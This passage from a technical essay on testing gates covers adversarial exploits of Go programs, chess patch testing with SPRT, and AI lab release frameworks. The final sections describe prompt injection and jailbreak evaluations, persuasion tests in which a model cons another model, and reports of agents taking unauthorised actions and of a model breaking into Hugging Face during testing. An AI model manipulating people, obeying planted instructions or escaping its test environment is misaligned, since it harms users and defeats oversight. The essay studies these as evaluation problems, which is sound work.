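| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 6% (no search), 0% (1,600) | 47% (4,096) |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 0% | 91% (512), 65% (4,096) |
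| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | – | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Under 5% (256) | 91% (512), 59% (4,096) |
| Transformer network | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

If a program passes when an adversary wins at most 10% of games, every defence with a result in the middle column passes against a known adversary, but every defence in the table fails against a new one. The search settings differ within some rows, but where both columns report them, the program used at least as much search against the new adversary as against the known one. Search makes these programs harder to beat, so the table probably understates the gap between known and new adversaries.

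Unlike the other programs, the transformer never trained against an adversary. The 2.5% win rate against it shows that an attack built for KataGo rarely works on an unfamiliar network, and the 78% win rate makes it unlikely that the convolutional design caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, since a program that plays only opponents like itself may never learn to handle rings.

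Most of the new adversaries still attacked rings, but they changed the ring's size and position or the shape of the stones inside it, and the defended networks failed to recognise the variation. An amateur could have escaped these attacks easily, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring first. One adversary instead got the December 2023 network to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating the board then stopped the network from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

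Defending against one fixed adversary is therefore easy, but a good score against it is a poor predictor of the score against the next one. The nine-round contest also made the program weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the original network won 66% of its games against the final defended one.

### The price of a new adversary

A defence that fails may still have increased the computing needed for an attack. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose measuring robustness by the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. Testers can find only an upper limit on this amount, because a better training method might need less. For a win rate of 50%, the computing used to train the policy itself is always an upper limit, since an identical copy would win half the games.

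Testers who start from an existing adversary also have to decide whether to count the compute used to train it. The adversary that beat the May 2024 KataGo network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits took 3,671 GPU-days to train in total, or 9% of the compute used to train the network. But 3,378 of those days had gone into an earlier adversary that Wang and colleagues had already built. An attacker who can download that earlier adversary needs only the extra training, which took about 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the network's training compute.

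Two adversaries trained against the final network of the nine-round contest show how much the test result depends on the search for an exploit. At 4,096 visits, one won 59% of games and the other won 4%. The first continued a series of adversaries that had used 7,337 GPU-days, while the second started from an early checkpoint and used 1,401. If the limit on an adversary's win rate were 10%, the network would fail against the first and pass against the second. The second adversary won 81% of games when the network had 512 visits, so the network would have failed against both at that setting.

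### Training against a population

Self-play gives a policy one kind of opponent, so a natural defence is to train it against many. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained a policy against a group of opponents that differed only in their random seeds. The policy and its opponents took turns learning. Each opponent got as much training as the policy, so with n opponents, the total amount of training is n + 1 times the policy's own.

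In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score points by hitting each other with a beam. Czempin and Gleave trained each policy for 25 million steps. An adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps, on average, to outscore a self-play policy. It needed almost twice as many against a policy trained with 80 opponents, but training that policy took the defender about 80 times as much work.

The outcome also depended on when the attack stopped. With a budget of 15 million steps, the self-play policies would fail on average and those trained with 80 opponents would pass. But Czempin and Gleave continued the attacks to 50 million steps, by which point the adversaries did better against the population-trained policies than against the self-play ones. The adversaries of self-play policies got worse after about 20 million steps, probably because their training was unstable. A tester who scores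 only an adversary's final checkpoint could therefore wrongly conclude that the policy it attacked is robust.

The averages also hide large differences between training runs. Czempin and Gleave attacked each of five self-play policies with three adversaries and found that some were easy to beat and others hard, though they differed only in seed. So an adversary's result against one run is a poor guide to how easily another run of the same method can be beaten.

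In Simple Push, a second game, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other has to work it out by watching. Training against two opponents made the policy clearly more robust, and training against up to 16 brought no clear further gain. Czempin and Gleave think the number of opponents needed may depend on how many broad strategies a game allows, and this game has only a few. Both games are far simpler than Go.

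### Defences that might still work

Adversaries defeated every Go defence in the table. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2024 program that combined a convolutional network with a transformer and handled ring positions better than a similar convolutional network, but it remained vulnerable. They suggest generating many more attacks to train against, which would require a way to find them with less computing. In the nine-round contest, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

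They also suggest letting the defended program keep learning while opponents probe it. That might work in deployment, but it makes testing harder, because a test result no longer applies once the policy changes. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults.

Newer work on a card game suggests that some defences may work much better than others, even if none is complete. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents for Legends of Code and Magic that were closely matched head to head finished 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. The study trained only one such opponent for each defence, so some of that gap could be luck.

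### Testing known and new adversaries separately

A tester can include both kinds of adversary in the following way:

1. Keep every adversary that has beaten an earlier candidate, along with its weights and search settings, and play all of them against each new candidate.
2. Freeze the candidate and train new adversaries against it, with a budget set in advance.
3. Pick the best new adversary and score it in new games, with the candidate using the amount of search it will use in practice.
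4. Report the results against known and new adversaries separately, each with its own threshold.
5. Add the new adversary to the collection for the next candidate.

Software developers call the first step regression testing, which checks that an old fault hasn't returned. It requires only playing the games. The tester should keep the old adversaries even after training stronger versions, because an adversary can lose its old skill as it learns a new one. When Wang and colleagues retrained the cyclic-adversary to beat the May 2023 network, its win rate against Latest at 4,096 visits fell from 97% to 56%.

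Training a new adversary should take much less compute than training the candidate did, since an attacker with that much compute could build an equally strong player. Every candidate should face adversaries trained with the same amount of compute, or a run could pass because its adversary had less training. It also helps to start adversaries from more than one point. Those that continue from a known attack quickly find variations of it, while those that start from an early checkpoint are more likely to find a different attack, such as the one that won by receiving two stones.

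Averaging the two results would hide the more important one. Against the May 2023 KataGo network, the known adversary won 0% of games and the retrained one won 47%, for an average of 23.5%. The network would pass a test that limited the average to 25%, even though the retrained adversary beats it in almost half of games. Adding more old adversaries that no longer work would lower the average further.

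If a known adversary wins, the developer has probably undone or lost an earlier repair and can compare the candidate with the version that had it. If only the new adversary wins, the developer has found a weakness that the earlier repairs didn't cover. Training the policy against that adversary will probably stop it from winning. It then becomes a known adversary, and the developer needs to train a new one against the repaired policy.

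## Gates that decide which policy is promoted during development

Many projects keep a current best policy and replace it only when a new one passes a test. Such a gate may run hundreds of times, so developers want it to use little compute, and the opponent that requires the least is usually the current best policy.

### AlphaGo Zero's gate

AlphaGo Zero is a Go program that DeepMind trained entirely by self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its gate. Training produced a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and each checkpoint played 400 games against the current best network. A checkpoint that won more than 55% of them became the new best network, which generated the next self-play games and was the opponent for later checkpoints.

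More than 55% of 400 games means at least 221 wins. The chance of passing depends on the checkpoint's true win rate against the current best:

| True win rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 48% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 52% | 11% |
| 55% | 48% |
| 60% | 98% |

A three-day training run of 700,000 steps produced about 700 checkpoints. If all of them had been only as strong as the current best, about 14 would have passed by luck. That would have done little harm, since an equally strong network generates equally good training games. But the threshold is so high that a checkpoint with a true win rate of 52%, which is a real improvement, fails about nine times in ten.

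These figures assume 400 independent games. In the test, the program always played the move its search had examined most, so games could differ only through other sources of randomness, such as the random rotations and reflections of the board during the search. If many games were alike, luck would affect the result more than the table suggests.

DeepMind dropped the gate in AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, which also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero kept a single network, updated it continually and always used the latest version for self-play (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It won 60 of 100 games against the AlphaGo Zero network from the three-day run. The programs also differed in hardware and training settings, so the match doesn't measure the effect of the gate, but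 it shows that strong play didn't require one. AlphaGo Zero used its gate to keep the training data good. Even without that gate, a developer choosing a policy to deploy needs some way to compare candidates.

### What a chain of promotions can hide

Passing this kind of gate shows only that a policy beats its predecessor. A series of such wins adds up to progress if a single rating describes each policy's strength, but it may not in a non-transitive game.

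Suppose the current best is the rock-heavy policy from the first example. Paper-heavy scores 58% against it, counting a tie as half a win, so it has about a 92% chance of passing a gate that requires 55% over 400 rounds. Scissors-heavy then has the same chance against paper-heavy, as does rock-heavy against scissors-heavy. If all three pass, the developer is back at the original policy, even though each promoted policy clearly beat the one it replaced.

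The football agent B would also have passed easily, since it beat A by about twelve goals a game. But it did far worse than A against the built-in bot. AlphaStar's plain self-play policy typically lost most of its games to at least one of its past versions. A developer can catch such cases by regularly testing the newest policy against much older ones and against opponents from outside the project.

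Interpreting a rating also requires results against outside opponents. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against the human champions Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their Elo calculation because ratings based on self-play alone would have been unrealistically high.

### Sequential testing

A gate with a fixed number of games uses as many for a clearly weak candidate as for a borderline one. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) checks the evidence after every game and stops once there is enough to decide.

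The tester states two hypotheses, for example that the candidate wins 50% of its games (H₀) or 55% (H₁). After each game, the tester takes the ratio of the result's probability under H₁ to its probability under H₀, and adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to a running total called the log-likelihood ratio (LLR). With no draws, a win adds ln(0.55/0.50) = 0.095 and a loss adds ln(0.45/0.50) = −0.105. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of each kind of error, the stopping bounds are ±ln(0.95/0.05) = ±2.94. The candidate passes when the total reaches the upper bound and fails when it reaches the lower one.

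| Games | Wins | Losses | LLR | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 | 44 | +0.70 | Continue |
| 200 | 113 | 87 | +1.60 | Continue |
| 300 | 170 | 130 | +2.51 | Continue |
| 341 | 194 | 147 | +3.00 | Pass |

With these settings, the test takes about 530 games on average if either hypothesis is exactly true. A test with a fixed number of games and the same error rates needs about 1,080. A candidate with a true win rate of 60% passes after about 200 games. The test takes longest, about 860 games on average, when the true win rate is near 52.5%, midway between the hypotheses.

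Draws add a third term. Debian's *SPRT.cpp*, the source code for a test of this kind, calculates

LLR = W ln(w₁/w₀) + D ln(d₁/d₀) + L ln(l₁/l₀),

where W, D and L are the numbers of wins, draws and losses, and w, d and l are their probabilities under each hypothesis.

Small differences take far longer to test. Michel, in *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference*, shows that a test's expected length grows with the inverse square of the gap between the hypotheses. For a gap of 6 points on one version of the Elo scale, a test averages about 28,000 games in the slowest case. Individual tests can run much longer, and Blass, in *SPRT questions*, quotes one that was still undecided after 233,707 games, with an LLR of 0.72.

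### How Stockfish accepts changes

That test came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers propose changes, called patches, to its code or its neural network, and volunteers' computers play the test games through a system called Fishtest. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a patch normally has to pass two sequential tests. Each side has 10 seconds for the game plus 0.1 seconds per move in the first test, and 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move in the second. A person then reviews the patch and may reject it.

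Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes how Fishtest scores games in pairs, with five possible results from two losses to two wins. This takes fewer games than scoring them singly. Fishtest also uses a generalised form of the SPRT that estimates unknown quantities, such as how often the two sides draw, from the game results.

The test is more lenient for patches that simplify the code, because simpler code is worth having even if the program gets no stronger. In one example, the test compared two hypotheses, a loss of 1.75 points and a gain of 0.25 on Fishtest's rating scale. The patch passed after 38,008 short games and 91,232 long ones, with only 139 more wins than losses in the long games. A patch that truly costs 0.75 points, midway between those hypotheses, would pass each test about half the time, so accepted simplifications could gradually weaken the program.

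Stockfish's developers therefore also run regression tests, which compare the current program with an earlier version. On 31 January 2020 they removed five accepted patches after one of these tests showed a loss, according to the commit message on *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848* (2020), a page from NCM, a site that tests Stockfish builds. Each patch had passed its own gate as an improvement. In the forum thread *Stockfish Reverts 5 Recent Patches* (Deberger, 2020), one contributor blamed an undemanding short test and developers who kept retrying until something passed. Another said that an earlier estimate put the average submitted patch at −1 Elo, with a standard deviation of 1. On that estimate, only about one patch in six helps, so patches that don't help but pass by luck can make up a noticeable share of those accepted.

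Gains from separate patches may also fail to add up. In the thread *Stockfish - single evasion extensions*, Stockfish developer Marco Costalba recalled a series of patches whose combined gain was about half the sum of their separate gains. Some of that shortfall would come from selection, since patches that pass have usually been a little lucky in testing, which inflates their measured gains.

### Gains against the previous version and against other engines

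Stockfish's gate has one opponent, and its developers have defended that choice. In *Stockfish testing*, a thread started by Uski, Joona Kiiski estimated that a patch changes the rating about twice as much in self-play as it does against other chess engines, so self-play makes small gains easier to detect.

Suppose a direct match of N games between the old and new versions is precise enough. If each version instead plays N games against other engines, the test takes 2N games, and the difference between the two scores has an error √2 times as large. Matching the precision of the direct match takes 4N games in total. If the gain against other engines is also only half as large as in the direct match, the error must be halved too, which raises the total to 16N. A developer who already has very precise results for the old version needs only 4N games to detect this smaller gain, because only the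 new version has to play.

Kiiski wrote in that thread that he had never seen a patch do well in self-play and fail against other opponents. But in another discussion, *On engine testing again!*, he said this happens "quite often" when a change affects how the program searches, though rarely when it affects how the program judges positions. He called self-play "a bit broken compass" that was still better than the alternatives, and advised testing against other engines before a release. Earlier in that discussion, Tord Romstad, another Stockfish developer, wrote that self-play might occasionally mislead about a single change, but that many self-play improvements together had so far always produced a gain against other engines too.

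Developers of other chess programs report that testing against the previous version can overstate or understate how much a change helps against other opponents. Bob Hyatt, in *Stockfish question*, describes changes that gained 5 Elo against the previous version but lost 5 against a range of opponents. In *ELO calculations can be confusing*, a new version of the engine OliThink was nearly 20 Elo better against other opponents but barely better against its predecessor, although another contributor pointed out that the margins of error were wide.

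These are mostly recollections in forum posts, not controlled experiments. They suggest that a one-opponent gate works fairly well for small changes to a chess program, provided the developers also compare it with outside programs occasionally. Blass said in Uski's thread that he knew of no statistically significant rock-paper-scissors cycle in computer chess, but developers can't assume that a new game has no such cycles.

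### The Hearthstone Battlegrounds gates

*Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reports a project in which tests against a simulated panel and against real opponents gave conflicting results. The game was Hearthstone Battlegrounds, in which eight players each buy characters and arrange them into a team that fights automatically. Players finish 1st to 8th, so an average player comes first 12.5% of the time. Over 20 days, language model agents built a simulator and used PPO to train 23 successive versions of a policy, TavernAgent. A person set the goals and settled unclear rules.

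The main test was a simulated exam against seven opponents. Their teams came from libraries that the agents built from recorded games and statistics on top human players, and later adjusted to resemble the opponents TavernAgent met in live games. No exam library was used for training. The project had five gates:

1. **Build.** A code change must pass the full set of software tests.
2. **Contract.** A policy may run only with the version of the simulator it trained on.
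3. **Comparison.** The agents compare policies only on the same simulator version and over several seeds.
4. **Delivery.** A candidate must do better on seeds that played no part in selecting it.
5. **Reality.** The policy plays ranked games against people, and the agents replay those games in the simulator to find differences.

Version 10 came first in 24.2% of its exam games, compared with 12.8% for its predecessor. Its rating on the live ladder then fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. The agents stopped live testing and traced the fall to two causes. In 18 of the 32 games the client software had failed, for example by stopping or leaving a turn unfinished. The policy also played poorly in the early and middle parts of the game, a weakness that had not shown up in the exam.

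Ma and Wang report live results with and without the games in which the client failed, but they group some versions together. A top-four finish counts as a good result.

| Versions | Games without failures | Top four | All games | Top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 10 | 80.0% | 24 | 79.2% |
| 8 to 10 | 47 | 66.0% | 68 | 54.4% |
| 11 | 87 | 78.2% | 89 | 78.7% |

The 21 games with failures for versions 8 to 10 ended in an average place of about 5.7, so the client caused much of these versions' poor results. Even without those games, versions 8 to 10 did worse than version 11, but a gap of 12 points between samples this small could be luck. The figures alone therefore don't prove that the exam missed a weakness, and that conclusion depends mainly on the agents' analysis of the games.

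The fourth gate came from a different mistake. The best of many checkpoints appeared to gain 1.2 to 2.1 points on the seeds used to select it, but it lost 0.7 points on unseen seeds. New seeds can't correct an unrealistic exam, though, because the same flaw can produce the same gain on any number of seeds.

Sometimes the exam itself gave misleading results. A search method seemed to raise the first-place rate by 23.6 points because its copies of the game contained the random numbers for future shops and battles. With new random numbers, the gain disappeared. At another point, the exam agreed with live results only because its late-game opponents were too strong and the simulator exaggerated how fast the policy's own team grew, and these two errors cancelled out. Agreement between a panel and live results is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if nobody has checked why they agree.

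Even a perfect panel of opponents would have left most of the faults found in live games in place. Of the 184 fixes that came from those games, only 14 adjusted the opponent libraries and exams, while 73 corrected differences in how the live software and the simulator presented the game to the policy.

The later versions did much better. Versions 19 to 23 had an average place of 2.37 in the 46 live games without client failures, or 2.54 in all 56. Ma and Wang also put eight of the versions into the same simulated games, where average placement improved with each later version, from 5.10 for the first to 3.95 for the last. This makes it unlikely that the project kept changing the policy without making it stronger overall. A newer version could still lose to one older version, though, because averaging over seven opponents can hide such a loss.

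### A worked gate specification

Suppose a developer is training a policy for a two-player card game that cannot end in a draw. The policy will play on a public server against people, some of whom will look for its weaknesses. The numbers below are illustrative and would differ for another game.

The first filter is a sequential test in which the candidate plays the current best policy. The two hypotheses are win rates of 45% and 50%, and the error rates are 5%. The test removes clearly worse candidates, usually within about 500 games. It doesn't require a candidate to clearly beat the current best policy, because a candidate can be better against all other opponents without doing so.

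**Panel, floors and games.** The candidate then plays 1,000 new games against each of six anchors, half from each seat. Each anchor has a floor, the lowest true win rate the developer will accept against it. The candidate clears the floor if its score is at least 2.5 standard errors above the floor, fails if it is at least 2.5 below, and is otherwise undecided. The table gives these limits in wins, with the results of an invented candidate.

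| Anchor | Floor | Fails at or below | Clears at or above | Candidate's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | 60% | 561 | 639 | 712 |
| Human-like model | 50% | 460 | 540 | 604 |
| Agent from another method | 45% | 410 | 490 | 548 |
| Older policy, attacking style | 45% | 410 | 490 | 561 |
| Older policy, defensive style | 45% | 410 | 490 | 463 |
| Known adversary | 90% | 876 | 924 | 951 |

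**Average threshold.** The candidate's true average win rate against the first five anchors must be at least 55%. Over 5,000 games, it passes with at least 2,838 wins and fails with 2,662 or fewer. The known adversary doesn't count towards the average because beating it is weak evidence of skill in ordinary play.

**Undecided band.** If a floor is undecided, the candidate plays 4,000 new games against that anchor, and only those games count. If the average is undecided, the candidate plays 4,000 new games against each of the five anchors. The margin is again 2.5 standard errors, but it is now half as wide. If the result is still undecided, the current policy stays.

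The invented candidate wins 2,888 games against the first five anchors, or 57.8%, which would be enough for promotion if the gate used only the average. Only its result against the defensive policy is undecided. It needs 1,879 wins in the 4,000 new games but gets 1,772, so it isn't promoted.

A candidate whose true win rate is exactly at a floor has about a 1% chance of clearing it over the two rounds. A candidate 5 points above every floor almost always clears them all, though it may need the second round.

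A candidate that has passed the earlier tests faces new exploiters, trained with 5% of the compute used to train the candidate. Half of that budget continues training the strongest known adversary, and the other half trains an exploiter from an early checkpoint. The best exploiter then plays 1,000 new games against the candidate. The limit on the exploiter's win rate is 60%, so the candidate passes if the exploiter wins 561 games or fewer and fails if it wins 639 or more. If the exploiter wins 562 to 638, the two play 4,000 new games, and the candidate passes only if the exploiter wins 2,322 or fewer of them.

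In some games, every candidate may fail this step, as many of the defended Go programs would have. The developer could then require only that exploiters given the same budget do no better against the candidate than against the current policy. That rule keeps the weakness from getting worse but doesn't show that the policy is hard to exploit.

A tester outside the training team controls the panel's anchors, floors and thresholds, and may change them only between candidates. Before a change takes effect, the last three promoted policies play both the old and new panels so that the tester can reset the thresholds. The training team may propose new anchors but not remove old ones. If an anchor is broken, the tester records the fault and repeats the affected games for both the candidate and the current policy.

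The tester logs every candidate, including those that fail. A failed candidate can't return without further training, because about one in a hundred candidates exactly at a floor would pass by luck. After every tenth promotion, the newest policy also plays the version from ten promotions earlier and two held-out opponents. It then plays a limited number of live games, and the tester marks software failures before checking who won.

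## Release gates in AI safety frameworks

Several companies that build large language models have published safety frameworks that explain how they consider the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, when deciding which models to release. Most thresholds in these frameworks are descriptions in words. The developer chooses the tests, including any opponents, and decides what score counts as crossing a threshold.

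### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can, for example, carry out a complete attack on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development as well.

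The release decision depends on two kinds of test. Capability tests look for signs that the model has crossed a threshold, and safeguard tests check whether the protections around it work. A model passes a capability test by scoring low, so it may pass falsely if testers fail to bring out everything it can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, just as an exploiter's winnings are a lower bound on how exploitable a policy is.

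OpenAI's own staff develop or choose the tests. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, approves the description of each threat and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's public summary of the safety framework it keeps under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Models go through a set of tests before release, with performance levels that OpenAI sets in advance. A model that reaches one of these levels may have crossed a threshold, but the result alone does not settle the matter. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" that also draws on outside evaluations and on red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave. The framework does not specify the performance levels or the opponents.

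In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it tightened its controls because of that doubt. This is like treating an "undecided" verdict as a crossing in a test with three verdicts. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI held back some larger training runs and restarted the main one on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements. It released Astra on 3 September as its first model at the Critical level.

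The threshold did change OpenAI's behavior, but OpenAI also wrote the new requirements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI has since found the framework inadequate for other reasons. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was replacing it after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a gate with three stages: research, use by employees, and public release. A model needs a safety review before moving to each new stage.

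In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it can't yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. For example, they should argue that the model won't make individuals and small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. For models that could help create new biological weapons, the argument must also cover teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities.

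These descriptions specify which real-world opponents matter, which is the first step in choosing a panel, but not which opponents to use in the test. Anthropic comes closest to specifying test opponents in its plans for models that could automate research. It wants its own red-teaming to find more jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find them. This sets a minimum strength for the test attackers but not their number or identity.

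Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on capability levels that the company defines itself. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework prescribes a panel of fixed opponents, so a developer could follow either framework while testing against one attacker or a hundred.

### Persuasion tests against one fixed model

The closest equivalent to a test against a single anchor is a pair of persuasion tests that OpenAI ran on several models in 2024 and early 2025. In MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist and tries to persuade another model to give it money. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get the other model to say a secret codeword without noticing that this is the goal. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the target in both. The results contributed to a rating for persuasion, a risk OpenAI tracked at the time. OpenAI rated models such as o1 and GPT-4.5 as medium, one level below the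 rating that would have blocked their release.

The success rate in these tests depends on both the persuader and GPT-4o. If OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a more suspicious model, the same persuader would have scored lower and looked safer.

A later test suggests how large this effect can be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a task in which an AI agent comes across a simulated message board with posts urging it to do things its user never asked for, such as disclosing private information. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed these instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra never did. If the writer of the posts were under test instead, with a 20% limit on successful manipulation, the same posts would put the writer over the limit against Sol and under it against Astra. OpenAI revised this test repeatedly to provoke the behaviour,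 so the posts may work better on some models than on others. They also can't reply to the agent, as a persuader in MakeMePay could.

Neither model is a good stand-in for a person. OpenAI wanted to measure the risk that a model would manipulate people, and success against GPT-4o is only indirect evidence of that. Tests against several target models would have shown whether a persuader had merely found a weakness in GPT-4o. OpenAI would still have had to compare the results with human results to show that any of the targets was a useful substitute.

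OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*. Persuasion is not among the three tracked categories or the five others that OpenAI set aside for research. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) described the change as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

The risk has since returned as "harmful manipulation", one of four categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, next to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI gives a table of risk levels for the other three but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory, so there is no published score that a model would have to reach. It argues that monitoring after release deals with many of these risks better than testing before release.

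### Attackers and attempts in a 2026 system card

Tests of resistance to malicious instructions come closer to using a panel of opponents, because they often involve several attackers. In a prompt injection, the attacker (the opponent) hides instructions in material that an AI agent (the policy under test) will read, such as a web page or an email. The agent fails if it follows them.

OpenAI had an outside company, Gray Swan, test Astra against 1,810 attacks selected from competitions held in early 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeded was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. If the limit were 10%, only Astra would pass.

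That verdict depends on the number of attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, p, in every scenario, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The results for 15 attempts then imply a p of 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for Sol. The other rows follow from the same assumption.

| Attempts | Astra | Sol | Passes at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 2.1% | Both |
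| 3 | 1.8% | 6.1% | Both |
| 15 (reported) | 8.5% | 27.0% | Astra only |
| 50 | 25.6% | 65.0% | Neither |
| 100 | 44.7% | 87.7% | Neither |

Real scenarios are not equally hard. At the other extreme, the attacks might always work in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the rest. Astra's figure would then be 8.5% after either one attempt or a hundred. The true figure for 100 attempts could lie anywhere between 8.5% and about 45%, so a tester can't work it out from the result for 15 attempts. OpenAI also plots the rates for one and ten attempts, which gives a better idea of how fast the risk grows.

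A developer who sets a limit therefore also has to state the number of attempts it covers. The right number depends on the real attackers. Someone who can send an agent thousands of emails gets many attempts, while someone whose first failure raises an alarm may get only one.

The measured improvement also depends on the source of the attacks. In its own tests of hidden instructions, OpenAI used GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it had also used to train Astra. The share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of 18. Against Gray Swan's attacks, failures fell by a factor of about three.

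Part of this difference comes from how each test counts failures, because OpenAI's figures are averages over single attempts. But if attempts don't build on one another, a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would produce at least one failure in 15 attempts at most about 3.1% of the time. Astra's figure against Gray Swan was 8.5%, so the outside attacks seem to have been harder for Astra than those from the attacker it trained against. With a 5% limit over 15 attempts, Astra would pass at 3.1% and fail at 8.5%.

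OpenAI also gave Astra a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models, including GPT-Red, had written them to defeat earlier GPT models. Half the prompts in each test came from a held-out attacker, which had produced none of the training data. This split is sensible because a large gap in results between the two halves would suggest that the model had learned to recognise its training attackers.

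The fixed prompts are less reliable for comparing Astra with older models. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models are likely to do worse, since the attackers designed the prompts to beat them. The same thing happened in Go, where adversaries trained against KataGo rarely beat other programs until researchers trained new adversaries. Astra's lead on the fixed prompts may reflect better defences, but some of it may be because nobody designed those prompts to beat Astra.

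Attackers that adapt to the model's answers generally succeed more often than fixed ones. OpenAI tested adaptive attackers separately, using held-out attackers that change their approach during a conversation. When an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. This applies the minimum rule to attempts instead of anchors, so the model becomes less likely to pass as n grows.

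A verdict also depends on exactly what the attacker faces. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the separate programs that screen conversations in the released product. In another set of tests, models worked in simulated offices with unclear instructions and complicated permissions. A written policy told them when to ask for confirmation before acting. These are the shares of tasks with a harmful or unauthorised outcome:

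| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

With a limit of 10%, only Astra passes without the policy, but all four pass with it. Sol and Luna also swap ranks, though the gaps between them are small. Testers should include the policy if they want to know what users will experience, and leave it out if they fear that an attacker might remove it.

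### Proposals for explicit gates

Some proposals from 2026 would make the release decision more mechanical. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, gives the most exact definition of a gate. It is a set of tests that the developer writes before building the feature it covers, so that nobody can adjust the tests to suit the result. Each test checks a claim that a measurement could disprove, and a computer runs the tests and returns a pass or a fail. Each new version must also pass all the earlier gates.

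Soni applied the method to his own open-source software for running AI agents, and the software's test suite grew from 122 to 563 tests. In one test, the software blocked all 432 attacks in a fixed collection. Even if we treat these as a random sample of possible attacks, the 95% Wilson interval for the true failure rate extends to 0.9%. The test also doesn't measure how well the software would resist an attacker who had studied it. Soni wrote the software, the gates and the evaluation himself, so an outside team would need to repeat the work before it could count as strong evidence that the method makes systems safer.

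Requiring a new version to pass every old test works well when each test always gives the same result. When results vary by chance, as they do with a large panel of fixed opponents, this rule can reject a sound system. If each of 563 tests independently had a 0.1% chance of failing a sound system, that system would fail at least one of them 43% of the time.

Another of Soni's ideas is easy to apply to panels. For each safety rule his software checks, he built deliberately broken versions of the system and confirmed that the check rejected them. A tester could likewise run a policy with a known fault against the panel. If the policy passes, the panel can't detect that fault.

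Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, match measures to situations to help developers of AI agents set release gates. They want gates to count rules broken during a task as well as final outcomes, since an agent can break a rule and still finish its task correctly. The survey offers no new experiment to show that such gates catch more faults. By its own comparison, none of seven earlier surveys made release gating a main subject.

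In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposes an earlier gate. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that the arguments can yet be as rigorous for AI. A safety case could include results from a panel of opponents, but it would also have to justify the choice of opponents.

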